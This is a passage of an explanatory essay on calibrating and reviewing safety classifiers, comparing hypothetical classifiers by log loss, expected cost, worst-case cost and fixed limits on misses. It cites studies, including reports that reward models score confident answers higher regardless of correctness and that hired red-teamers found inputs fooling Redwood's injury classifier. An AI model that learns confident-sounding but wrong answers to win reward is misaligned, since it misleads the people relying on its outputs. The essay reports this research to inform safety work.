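Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident, but this is not true of all later ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six types of image classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three newer types, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident, as B is. One of them looks worse than an older model until both are recalibrated:

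| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Someone who compared only the raw calibration errors would choose the older model, which is less accurate and, after a one-number correction, less well calibrated. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. But at high cost ratios, an underconfident model can lead a user to flag everything, as the costs of raw B show.

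Language models are usually well calibrated after their initial training on text, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews several studies in which later training to make them more helpful worsened their calibration. One reason is that the reward models used in this training can score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves, and developers seldom notice because they do not measure it.

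The reward used in reinforcement learning affects a language model's calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small language models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. A developer who uses a language model as a safety classifier should therefore recheck its calibration after each round of training.

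Recalibration also depends on the new cases resembling the held-out ones. Hekler and colleagues recalibrated their models on ordinary photographs, then tested them on images with blur, noise and other damage at five levels of severity. The corrections worked well at the two mildest levels but could worsen calibration at the highest. For the model EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. EVA had been underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the correction made it more confident, but it was less accurate on the damaged images.

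## Confident errors and why review can miss them

Recalibration cannot pick out A's ten misses, but a person who examined the cases might. Many safety-critical systems accept the classifier's high-confidence predictions and send the other cases to an expert. The expert can catch A's errors only if A made them with low confidence.

### Selective classification

Researchers call this arrangement selective classification, and the idea goes back to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on character recognition. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier combined with a signal of how much to trust each prediction, often the classifier's confidence. If the signal reaches a chosen level, the system acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person.

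Two figures describe how such a system performs:

coverage = cases the system decides itself / all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases it decides itself / cases it decides itself

Passing on more cases lowers coverage and, if the signal is any good, lowers selective risk too. If a system passes on everything, it makes no decisions from which to calculate selective risk. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) treats the figure as undefined in this case, since calling it zero would make a useless system look perfect.

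Suppose the developer of A, B and C has recalibrated all three and has a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The system sends the reviewer the cases with the lowest confidence first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence after recalibration | 0.999 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cases with that confidence | 9,910 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Reviews needed to remove every mistake | 9,910 | 0 | 300 |
| Coverage with that many reviews | 0.9% | 100% | 97% |

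C gives 300 cases a one in three chance of danger, and all 100 dangerous cases are among them. Reviewing those 300 catches every danger and clears every false alarm. A's ten misses share their score with 9,900 harmless cases, so the reviewer has to check all 9,910 to be certain of finding them. Checking 300 of these at random would find 0.3 misses on average. For a 95% chance of finding all ten, the reviewer would have to check about 9,860.

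A's accuracy makes this look worse. Rabanser and Papernot compare each selective classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every wrong prediction below every right one. At A's accuracy of 99.9%, reviewers using the ideal ranking would need to check only ten predictions to catch every error.

C's original confidence is 0.95 on all 10,000 cases, so a developer can't use it to choose which cases to review without first recalibrating C. A developer who skips recalibration could get the same result by reviewing every case C flags.

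### What review costs

Review also changes the cost comparison between A and C. Let a perfect review cost *v*, on the scale where a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *r*. For a case with probability *p* of being dangerous, passing it costs *pr* on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*, as before, so review is the cheapest option when

*v*/*r* < *p* < 1 − *v*.

If the cost ratio is 50 and a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, review is worthwhile for any case with a probability of danger between 0.002 and 0.9. C's 300 uncertain cases are well inside this range, but A's 9,910 cases are below it, at 0.001.

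| | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 991 (9,910 cases) |
| B | 0 | no review needed |
| C | 200 | 30 (300 cases) |

C with review is better than A without it whenever preventing one miss is worth more than 30 reviews. Reviewing A's 9,910 cases is worthwhile only when preventing one miss is worth more than 991 reviews.

Without a reviewer, C had a lower cost than A only at cost ratios above 20. If a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, C has the lower cost at any ratio above 3. When a false alarm means a needless operation and a review means a second look at a scan, C's false alarms are a much weaker objection to using it than they seemed without review.

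### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, and C depends on them more than A does. A flags 90 of the 100 dangerous cases on its own, while C with review leaves all 100 for the reviewer to catch. If the reviewer catches 90% of them, C's system misses ten, as many as A misses without any review. With a less reliable reviewer, C's system would miss more than A does.

Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. At a cost ratio of 50, C's 300 reviews would lead to five misses and ten false alarms, for a total cost of 290 including the reviews themselves. Flagging all 300 cases without review would cost only 200. With this reviewer, review has a lower total cost than flagging everything only when the cost ratio is below 32. When a miss is very costly, it can be safer to act on every uncertain case than to let a person clear some of them.

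These figures assume that the reviewer is as reliable on uncertain cases as on others, which is optimistic if people and classifiers find the same cases difficult. It is also optimistic to assume that a reviewer would stay reliable through A's 9,910 cases, because only about one in a thousand is dangerous and it would be easy to lose concentration.

### Confident errors in radiology

The example was built so that C is uncertain about all its dangerous cases. A real system may be confident about many of its most harmful errors. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. For each answer option, a radiologist recorded whether choosing it could plausibly lead to real harm, a serious delay or major mismanagement of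 a patient. A wrong answer that could do so counts as a high-risk error.

The study tested 34 language models under six conditions. In standard retrieval, the model receives the question along with passages from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia. In agentic retrieval, it receives a structured report that another system compiled over several rounds of searching and reasoning. In the clean evidence condition, it receives a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer. This shows what ideal information could achieve, but a hospital could not use it in practice.

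| Average over 34 models | No sources | Standard retrieval | Agentic retrieval | Clean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 94.1% |
| High-risk errors | 12.0% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 8.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers that contradict the clean evidence | 12.7% | 11.7% | 9.0% | 2.3% |

Moving from standard to agentic retrieval raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points. Dangerous overconfidence is the share of questions on which a model makes a high-risk error with at least 0.8 confidence. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose agentic retrieval.

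Based on the table, about 59% of high-risk errors had a confidence of 0.8 or higher with standard retrieval, and about 78% did with agentic retrieval. If a hospital sent only answers below 0.8 to a radiologist, the radiologist would see about four in ten of the high-risk errors with standard retrieval but only about two in ten with agentic retrieval. A higher cutoff would not help much, because average confidence with agentic retrieval was 96.8% on correct answers and 93.0% on high-risk errors.

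RadSaFE-200 measures accuracy, so it does not directly test the case against low log loss. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly and checking how stable its answers were, which differs from a classifier's confidence. A model that always picks the same wrong option therefore has a confidence of 1. The increase in high-risk errors is also small, between one and two questions out of 200 for the average model. The change in overconfidence is larger, at four or five questions, but it varied between models. Compared with having no sources, agentic retrieval made dangerous overconfidence worse in 18 of the 34 models and better in 14.

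Nor do accuracy and safety always diverge. Clean evidence raised accuracy and reduced high-risk errors in all 34 models.

A hospital might use other language models as reviewers to save time, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models that decided by majority vote. When the models answered without sources, all three members of a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. If errors were independent, three models that each had the 34 models' average error rate of 26.5% would all be wrong on only about 1.9% of questions.

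The high-risk errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error when they had no sources. On one question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 of the errors were high-risk. Agreement between models would be falsely reassuring on such questions.

### Which errors a signal leaves undetected

For the same classifier, the signal used to rank predictions can make a large difference to how many confident errors get through review. Gogulapati's *ShiftGuard* trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared several ways of ranking its predictions. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong, an accuracy of 92.92%.

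One signal was entropy, which measures how spread out the classifier's probabilities are over the ten classes. Another combined entropy and confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from those of typical images in the predicted class. The table shows how many errors remained among the images that each signal ranked as most trustworthy:

| Coverage | Images accepted | Errors with entropy | Errors with the combined signal |
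|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 111 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 171 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 286 |

The two signals look equally good at 90% coverage, but at 50% the combined signal lets through more than four times as many errors. A safety team that wants automatic decisions only on the clearest cases would care about the results at low coverage, which a comparison at 90% would not show.

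Average measures also failed to show the difference. Gogulapati tested a third signal, which combined entropy and confidence without the distance measure, and it too let through only eight errors at 50% coverage. Both combined signals estimate the probability that a prediction is wrong, so both can be given a Brier score. The scores were almost identical, at 0.0533 without distance and 0.0535 with it. Expected calibration error was even slightly better with distance, at 0.0192 against 0.0261. Two signals with nearly the same average score can therefore differ by a factor of four in the number of errors they let through among the predictions rated most reliable, and A benefits from the same weakness of averages.

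The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset, and all errors are weighted equally, even though the most common one, confusing a cat with a dog, does no harm. But the gap between the two combined signals is too large to come from the choice of test images alone. When Gogulapati repeatedly resampled the images, the combined signal that included distance stayed clearly worse at ranking errors.

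Even with entropy, the better signal, having a person review the 1,000 least trusted images would catch 427 of the 708 errors and leave 40% undetected.

### Why better calibration can make review less useful

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that better calibration often makes review less effective. The paper measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, using an AUC that compares these two groups instead of dangerous and harmless cases.

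After recalibration, at a threshold of 0.5, this error-detection AUC is 0.50 for A, no better than chance, and 0.99 for C. A is more accurate at that threshold, with ten errors to C's 100, but only C's confidence helps a reviewer choose which predictions to check.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several methods for improving calibration. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. Label smoothing trains it to give the true class slightly less than full probability. CS-KD and the L1 penalty discourage extreme outputs in other ways.

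| Training method | Error-detection AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.7% |
| L1 penalty | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 86.9% |
| CS-KD | 85.9% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% |

Mixup reduced the network's calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97%, but it made errors harder to detect. Predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are calibrated when four are right for every one that is wrong, but review works best when right and wrong predictions never share the same confidence. Many calibration methods correct overconfidence by lowering confidence on nearly every case, including easy ones, which can remove the difference in confidence between easy and hard cases.

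The AUC fell less on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, no method reduced it by more than 2.3 points in any of four networks. On ImageNet, the three methods that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The evidence from CIFAR-10 makes label smoothing a real concern, but these results do not show that better calibration always comes with a large drop in AUC.

Zhu and colleagues also improved error detection, calibration and log loss together by combining two training methods that look for flat minima, settings of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. For the same 110-layer network, the AUC rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, while calibration error fell from 4.14% to 0.50% and log loss from 0.288 to 0.168. Lower log loss therefore need not make errors harder to detect. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the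 study, reports that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also make errors on familiar ones harder to detect.

### The debate about recalibration

The methods in the table all change how a network is trained. A finished network can also be recalibrated, but researchers disagree about how this affects review. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling hardly helped and could slightly hurt, while a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues found that it can help.

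Rabanser and Papernot explain why recalibration usually has little effect on review. Review depends only on how the confidence signal ranks predictions. If recalibration changes the confidence values but keeps their order, the same cases go to the reviewer at every level of coverage.

Temperature scaling always preserves the order of inputs by confidence when there are two classes, but it can change that order slightly when there are three or more. Suppose a classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Its confidence is higher on the first image. At a temperature of 0.5, the order reverses, because confidence becomes 0.69 on the first image and 0.79 on the second. Such changes can improve the ranking a little, which is consistent with what Galil and colleagues found.

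In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration in three networks of different sizes but left their selective performance almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because their predictions differ on some cases and averaging ranks those cases lower in confidence.

Recalibration turned C's useless confidence into a nearly perfect signal because it kept the order of C's scores but not of its confidence. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both mean a confidence of 0.95, so all 10,000 cases were tied before recalibration. Afterward, the 300 high-scoring cases had lower confidence than the rest. A developer with a two-class safety classifier should therefore recalibrate before choosing cases for review, using a method that can correct the two classes separately. Temperature scaling would not be enough for C, because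 it would leave all the cases tied.

A study of intensive care models by Lechuga López and colleagues shows that the rare class matters most for review. Removing the predictions that one model, MedFuse, was least sure about should have improved its ability to rank patients by risk. But its AUC, averaged over 25 conditions, fell from 0.739 on all patients to an average of 0.705 as the researchers removed uncertain cases. Part of this fall may come from the measure, because few patients with a rare condition remain after many cases are removed. But the models also did worst on conditions where they were overconfident about the patients who had them.

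Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average AUC under selection from 0.705 to 0.764 but more than doubled its overall calibration error, from 2.08% to 4.88%. Temperature scaling left the AUC under selection unchanged. Someone choosing by overall calibration would therefore have rejected the version that worked best with review. This evidence is suggestive at most, because results varied widely between conditions, and Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains across their models as small and rarely statistically significant.

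### Finding errors without relying on confidence

A second model might catch a classifier's errors when the classifier's own confidence does not reveal them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tried this in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, using a classifier that sorted skin lesions into four benign and three malignant types. Confusing two benign types may do little harm, but confusing a benign type with a malignant one can be dangerous.

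Their system works in three steps:

1. A second model reads the classifier's seven probabilities and predicts whether its answer is wrong.
2. If so, a third model predicts whether the error crosses the line between benign and malignant.
3. If it does, the system switches to the most probable type on the other side of that line.

This approach reduced dangerous errors by 34.1% on skin lesions and by 12.57% on images of prostate tissue. However, a dangerous error can be either a missed cancer or a false alarm, so the figures do not show how many more cancers the system would catch. The second model also raised many false alerts. When it predicted an error, it was right 66% of the time for skin lesions and 49% for prostate tissue.

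The approach depends on the classifier's probabilities looking different when it is wrong. Seven probabilities can show such a pattern even when the highest one is large. A outputs only a single score, which has no pattern to detect, so a second model would need to look at the cases themselves.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest a test based on the same idea. If a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, that confidence is missing some information about the errors. For A, this means collecting known misses and training a model to recognize them from the original inputs. If it worked, reviewers could focus on a manageable group of cases, and review could deal with A's errors after all. But ten misses are very few to train on, and a developer who can recognize them may do better to retrain A.

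### When confidence stays high after a change

Review that worked in testing can also stop working after deployment. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images differed more from the training images, selective classifiers fell further below the ideal ranking. The classifiers became confident in wrong answers, so setting aside uncertain cases no longer removed most of the errors.

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input instead of text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. If a developer updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier receives embeddings that it was not trained on. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*.

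Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. They then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language models. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the predictions made with 90% confidence, only 56% were right.

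Sahoo and colleagues define a silent failure as a wrong prediction with confidence above 0.8. They report that 72% of errors were silent, but also that silent failures made up 38.4% of all test comments, which would be closer to 80% of errors. With either figure, a reviewer who saw only the less confident predictions would miss most of the errors, and someone monitoring average confidence might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

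The experiment shows how this can happen but not how often, because it used simulated noise rather than a real model update. The noise was also much larger than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate noise of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree in the embedding, but they add random noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. A real update might change the embedding less, or in a less damaging way.

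The advice to retrain the classifier after each update and test it on newly labeled examples is still sensible. Labeled examples would reveal the drop in accuracy immediately, whereas the classifier's confidence alone might not.

### Is there a direct case of the reversal?

Classifiers like A probably occur in practice, because ordinary training losses do not usually reflect how much harm an error does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes this point about driving, and *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) makes it about medical imaging.

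No published comparison in driving perception or medical imaging seems to show the model with the lower average log loss doing clearly worse on critical cases. Flores and colleagues' comparison of breast cancer risk models comes close, since the model with the worst log loss was the best for treatment decisions. But those were not imaging models, and the result was a weighted cost rather than a count of missed cancers.

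In driving, the nearest case involves accuracy. Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, tested Google's Gemma-4-12B on 5,519 questions about scenes recorded by a car's cameras. They then trained it further with rewards for correct answers, which raised its accuracy from 73.78% to 75.43%. Its results on one important category got worse, however:

| Type of question | Questions | Right before | Right after |
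|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perception and prediction | 691 | 459 | 500 |
| Safety-critical prediction | 659 | 542 | 530 |
| Safety-critical planning | 607 | 448 | 465 |
| Other safety-critical questions | 692 | 462 | 474 |

Safety-critical questions include where a hazard will move and whether a pedestrian intends to cross. Rickesh and colleagues conclude that the training improved accuracy on routine situations but reduced it on rare dangerous ones, because every question was rewarded equally. They propose larger rewards for safety-critical questions.

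The results support a weaker conclusion, that the model improved less on safety-critical questions than on the rest. It got 1,469 safety-critical questions right after training, up from 1,452, a gain of 0.9 points compared with 2.1 on the remaining questions. All but one of the safety-critical categories improved. The fall of 12 correct answers in that category could be chance. If training changed answers there as often as elsewhere, it changed about 40 of them, and a net loss of 12 is a little under two standard deviations. One result of that size is not very surprising among 13 categories.

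Medical imaging offers better evidence that averages can hide dangerous weaknesses, though it doesn't show that a lower loss causes them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes datasets in which one label covers several kinds of case, so a model can do well on the label overall but badly on one kind. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which tended to be rare, hard to see or poorly labeled.

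*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) illustrates the danger with lung cancer. If the most aggressive types are rarer than the others, a learning algorithm may raise overall accuracy by allowing more errors on them. This would be a reversal like the one between A and B, but the paper describes it as a possibility, not a result.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows a similar problem for groups that developers already know about. On two image datasets, larger models trained in the ordinary way had lower average error, reaching 4% to 5%, but their error on the worst-served group stayed close to that of guessing or exceeded it. A developer who chose models by average error would have seen steady improvement and missed that this group hardly benefited.

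It is less clear whether larger models harm such groups. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) describes one study in which models larger than necessary to fit the training data did worse on minority groups because they learned misleading patterns. Another study, covering more architectures and ways of starting training, found that larger models either helped those groups or made no difference.

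A developer can check for a reversal by comparing average loss and misses within each important group, but this requires knowing which group each case belongs to. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the information hospitals record often does not match the groups on which a model fails, and some of it may be missing. This difficulty may partly explain the lack of a clear published case, since few developers have the labels needed to find one.

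## Expected cost, worst cases and fixed limits on misses

At a threshold of 0.5 B makes no mistakes, so no rule for weighing mistakes can count against it. C is harder to defend, because it avoids A's ten misses only by raising 200 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 20 both have a total cost of 200, which makes it a good ratio at which to compare three rules a developer might follow:

- Choose the classifier with the lowest expected cost.
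- Choose the one with the lowest cost in its worst cases.
- Set a fixed limit on misses, and use other measures only to choose among the classifiers that meet it.

Under the expected cost rule, A and C tie. The other two rules favor C.

### Why the more accurate classifier has the worse failures

Salako (2020) proved in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* that among classifiers with the same expected cost, the one that fails least often has the largest failures. Salako uses "loss" to mean the cost of a mistake, not log loss.

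To apply the result, put costs on a scale where a miss costs 1. At a cost ratio of 20, a false alarm then costs *f* = 0.05. A and C both have an expected cost of *e* = 0.001 per case. Salako's formulas give the lowest and highest accuracy that a classifier with these costs can have:

lowest accuracy = (*f* − *e*)/*f* = (0.05 − 0.001)/0.05 = 98%

highest accuracy = 1 − *e* = 1 − 0.001 = 99.9%

C is exactly at the lower extreme and A exactly at the upper one. Replacing one miss with 20 false alarms leaves the cost unchanged but adds 19 errors, so at a given cost, accuracy is highest when every error is a miss and lowest when every error is a false alarm. A classifier with five misses and 100 false alarms would also cost 200, and its accuracy would be 98.95%.

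A developer who used accuracy to break the tie would therefore choose the classifier with the worst failures. But the trade-off applies only when expected costs are equal. B is more accurate than both A and C and has no failures, so high accuracy alone does not imply severe failures.

Salako also studies systems that combine the answers of several classifiers, which suggests a way to avoid choosing between A and C. Both flag the same 90 dangerous cases and pass the same 9,700 harmless ones. They disagree on the other 210, ten of which are dangerous. A system that ran both classifiers could flag those 210 cases when *r* is above 20 and pass them when it is below, so its expected cost would match the lower of the two at every ratio. A perfect reviewer could correct every mistake by checking only those 210 cases, compared with 300 for C alone.

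### The cost of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a common measure of worst-case cost, comes from finance. Holland and Tanabe define it as the average of a chosen share of the largest losses. Calculating it for a classifier means sorting the cases by the cost of the classifier's mistakes and averaging the costs of the chosen share at the top.

Take the costliest 1%, which is 100 of the 10,000 cases. For A, these are ten misses at 20 each and 90 cases that cost nothing, an average of 2. For C, they are 100 false alarms at 1 each, an average of 1. The result depends heavily on the share:

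| Share of cases | Number of cases | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Costliest 1% | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Costliest 2% | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

C does better for any share below 2%, and the two are equal at 2% and above. The measure equals the expected cost when it covers all cases.

It matters that these averages use costs, not log loss. Over the 1% of cases with the highest log loss, A averages 0.69 and C averages 3.00, because C's false alarms are confident errors and there are more of them. C has the lower average only when it is taken over less than about 0.23% of cases. Holland and Tanabe present conditional value at risk as a criterion for any loss a developer chooses. A developer who applied it to log loss, hoping to avoid misses, could end up choosing A.

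### Does this count the same harm twice?

The cost ratio already accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 20 is the right ratio once everything has been considered, then ten misses are exactly as bad as 200 false alarms, and there is no remaining reason to prefer C.

At a share of 1%, A's average is *r*/10 and C's is 1, so C does better at any cost ratio above 10, instead of 20. The threshold is lower because the measure leaves out half of C's false alarms, since only 100 of the 200 fit into the costliest 1%. It does not reflect any extra harm in A's misses. At a share of 0.1%, the measure leaves out 190 of the false alarms, and C does better at any ratio above 1. A developer who thinks that 20 understates the harm of a miss should raise the ratio, which other people can then see and dispute.

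A better reason to look beyond expected cost is that the harm from several misses may not simply add up. Ten missed attacks might be manageable if spread over a year but overwhelm responders if they all came on the same day. Neither a fixed cost per miss nor an average over the costliest cases accounts for when the misses happen, so the relevant figure is the total cost over a period.

If errors are independent, bad periods are not much worse than average ones. Suppose A and C keep their error rates on later batches of 10,000 cases. With A, about one batch in 70 would have 18 or more misses, costing at least 360. With C, the cost would reach only about 230 that often. Over a million cases, the total cost typically varies by about 3% for A and 0.7% for C, so an organization that handles many cases has little reason to accept a higher average cost for less variation. This changes if misses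 cluster, for example because attackers discover what A overlooks and exploit it repeatedly.

Another reason is that expected cost ignores how harm is distributed. It treats ten people who each lose 20 as equal to 200 people who each lose 1, though one might reasonably think the ten have a stronger claim to protection. Giving them extra protection could count the same concern twice, depending on how the developer set the cost ratio between misses and false alarms. If the ratio measures only what each person loses, it leaves this concern out. If it comes from asking doctors how many needless operations they would accept to avoid one missed cancer, as the thresholds for the ovarian tumor model did, their answers probably already include it.

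### A fixed limit on misses

Suppose the developer accepts at most one miss per 100 dangerous cases. A fails this test with ten, while B and C pass. The developer then compares B and C by cost or any other sensible measure and chooses B. If B is not available, the choice is C, whatever its accuracy or log loss. (Showing that a classifier will stay within such a limit on new cases takes many more than 100 dangerous test cases.)

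The main argument for a limit is that some harms cannot be undone and have no agreed cost. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) treats a mistake as a safety issue only when its human cost exceeds some threshold. It argues that for systems such as cars, it is nearly impossible to list all the outcomes, let alone find out how costly people think each one is. Society and the field of application often define acceptable accident rates instead. A limit can also rule out every available classifier, whereas a ranking by cost always puts one first.

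A fixed limit on misses is also harder to argue around than an expected-cost comparison. With expected cost, a developer who wants to release A only has to argue that the cost ratio is 15 and not 25. Ten misses are harder to explain away when the limit is one.

### The classifier that flags everything

A limit on misses has an obvious loophole, which is a classifier that flags every case. It never misses, so it meets any limit:

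| At a cost ratio of 20 | A | B | C | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 200 | 0 | 200 | 9,900 |
| Average over the costliest 1% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional value at risk doesn't solve the problem either. Over the costliest 1% of cases, flagging everything looks as good as C, because the measure includes only 100 of the 9,900 false alarms. Only the total cost shows how bad flagging everything is.

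If C is available, the loophole does no harm, because C also meets the limit and has far fewer false alarms. But if the developer has only A, the only way to meet the limit is to flag everything, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 990 times as bad as a false alarm. At lower ratios, the limit makes the developer replace a useful classifier with one that just flags everything.

So setting a limit on misses still means weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of false alarms. Choosing C over A means accepting 20 false alarms for each miss avoided, and flagging everything instead of using A means accepting 990. Calculating this ratio before adopting a limit is worthwhile because it may be one that nobody would have agreed to.

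In effect, the rule also gives infinite weight to the miss that crosses the limit, and only ordinary weight to misses below it. At a ratio of 20, a classifier with two misses and no false alarms would fail the test with a total cost of only 40, while one that flags everything would pass with a total cost of 9,900.

In practice, avoiding unsafe errors can add only a modest number of false alarms. *Active Sampling-based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2017) describes a classifier that predicts the conditions under which a control system meets its requirements. Penalizing unsafe errors five times as heavily in training cut them from 1.30% to zero but raised the total error rate from 2.58% to 9.50%. That is about six extra false alarms for each unsafe error avoided. On separate validation data, unsafe errors fell from 2.80% to zero and total errors rose from 4.44% to 9.60%, or about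 three extra false alarms per unsafe error avoided. Accuracy alone would clearly favor the original classifier in both cases.

False alarms can also cause misses, because people learn to ignore a system that often raises them. All of A's alarms are real, but only one in three of C's is. If staff ignored a random tenth of C's alarms, they would miss ten dangerous cases, as many as A does, and still act on 180 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 20, the total would be 380, nearly twice A's. If the system flags everything, only one alarm in 100 is real, and people would probably stop paying attention.

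In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan interviews a researcher whose team at Redwood Research used a language model to continue fan fiction one sentence at a time, and a classifier to reject sentences that introduced an injury. The system drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one. A classifier that always answered "unsafe" would have let no injuries through, but the system would never have continued the story. The team therefore also asked people to rate the accepted sentences, and found that filtering did not noticeably lower their quality.

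Ziegler considers this a better measure than the rate of false alarms. In that system, a false alarm only means drawing another sentence, so almost nothing is lost and a very cautious classifier makes sense. That much caution is harder to justify when a false alarm leads to surgery.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, distinguishes settings where average performance is enough from settings where it is not. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

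In such a setting, developers can train the system on the decisions that come up. When conditions change, it may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the mistakes add up to much harm. Developers do not have to foresee every dangerous case, because no single mistake can do great damage.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The system makes *T* decisions, a single decision can change the total outcome by at most *ρ*, and retraining takes *k* decisions to catch up. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that is fully aligned, to grow no faster than

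*ρk*√*T*.

The average shortfall per decision is then at most about *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks over time. Ignoring constant factors, with *ρ* = 1 and *k* = 100, this bound is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, *ρ* is as large as the total at stake, and the formula provides no guarantee.

By this definition, tumor screening can be low-stakes for a health system even though a missed cancer is irreversible for the patient. No single miss prevents the hospital from finding its mistakes and improving the classifier, so comparing classifiers by expected cost is reasonable with a suitably high cost ratio. The same reasoning does not apply to a classifier that guards against an event from which nobody could recover, because there would be no later cases to make up for a miss.

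The delay *k* also gives a reason to prefer C at a ratio of 20, and this reason does not count any harm twice. A false alarm is usually discovered when someone checks the flagged case, but misses can be very hard to identify, as Salako points out for cybersecurity and medical diagnosis. The developer of C will therefore probably learn about its mistakes, and be able to correct them, sooner. A comparison on a fixed test set does not show this advantage.

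In a high-stakes setting, Ziegler says, the system has to be right every time or very close to it, because a few actions could cause an irreversible catastrophe. More recoverable failures might be acceptable at some low rate. Filan describes the aim as adding nines of reliability, from 90% to 99%, 99.9% and beyond. Classifier A is right on 99.9% of all cases but catches only 90% of the dangerous ones.

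Setting a limit close to zero is much easier than meeting it. Redwood's team hired people to find examples that fooled the classifier, then trained it on those examples. Ziegler calls the results a little disappointing. The training did not measurably improve reliability on ordinary text. It helped against the kinds of attack the team had trained on, but other attacks probably still worked.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that if people cannot understand what the AI system is doing, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that each matter little. Expected cost would include this harm only if someone could recognize and count it at each step.

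### Putting severity into the loss

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that included Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, also objects that loss functions usually do not distinguish errors by their effect on safety. Its example is a car's pedestrian detector. Missing a pedestrian is catastrophic, while detecting one who isn't there is a lesser but still "major" error, because the car may brake abruptly for no reason. False alarms are therefore a safety problem too, and a limit on misses alone would not control them.

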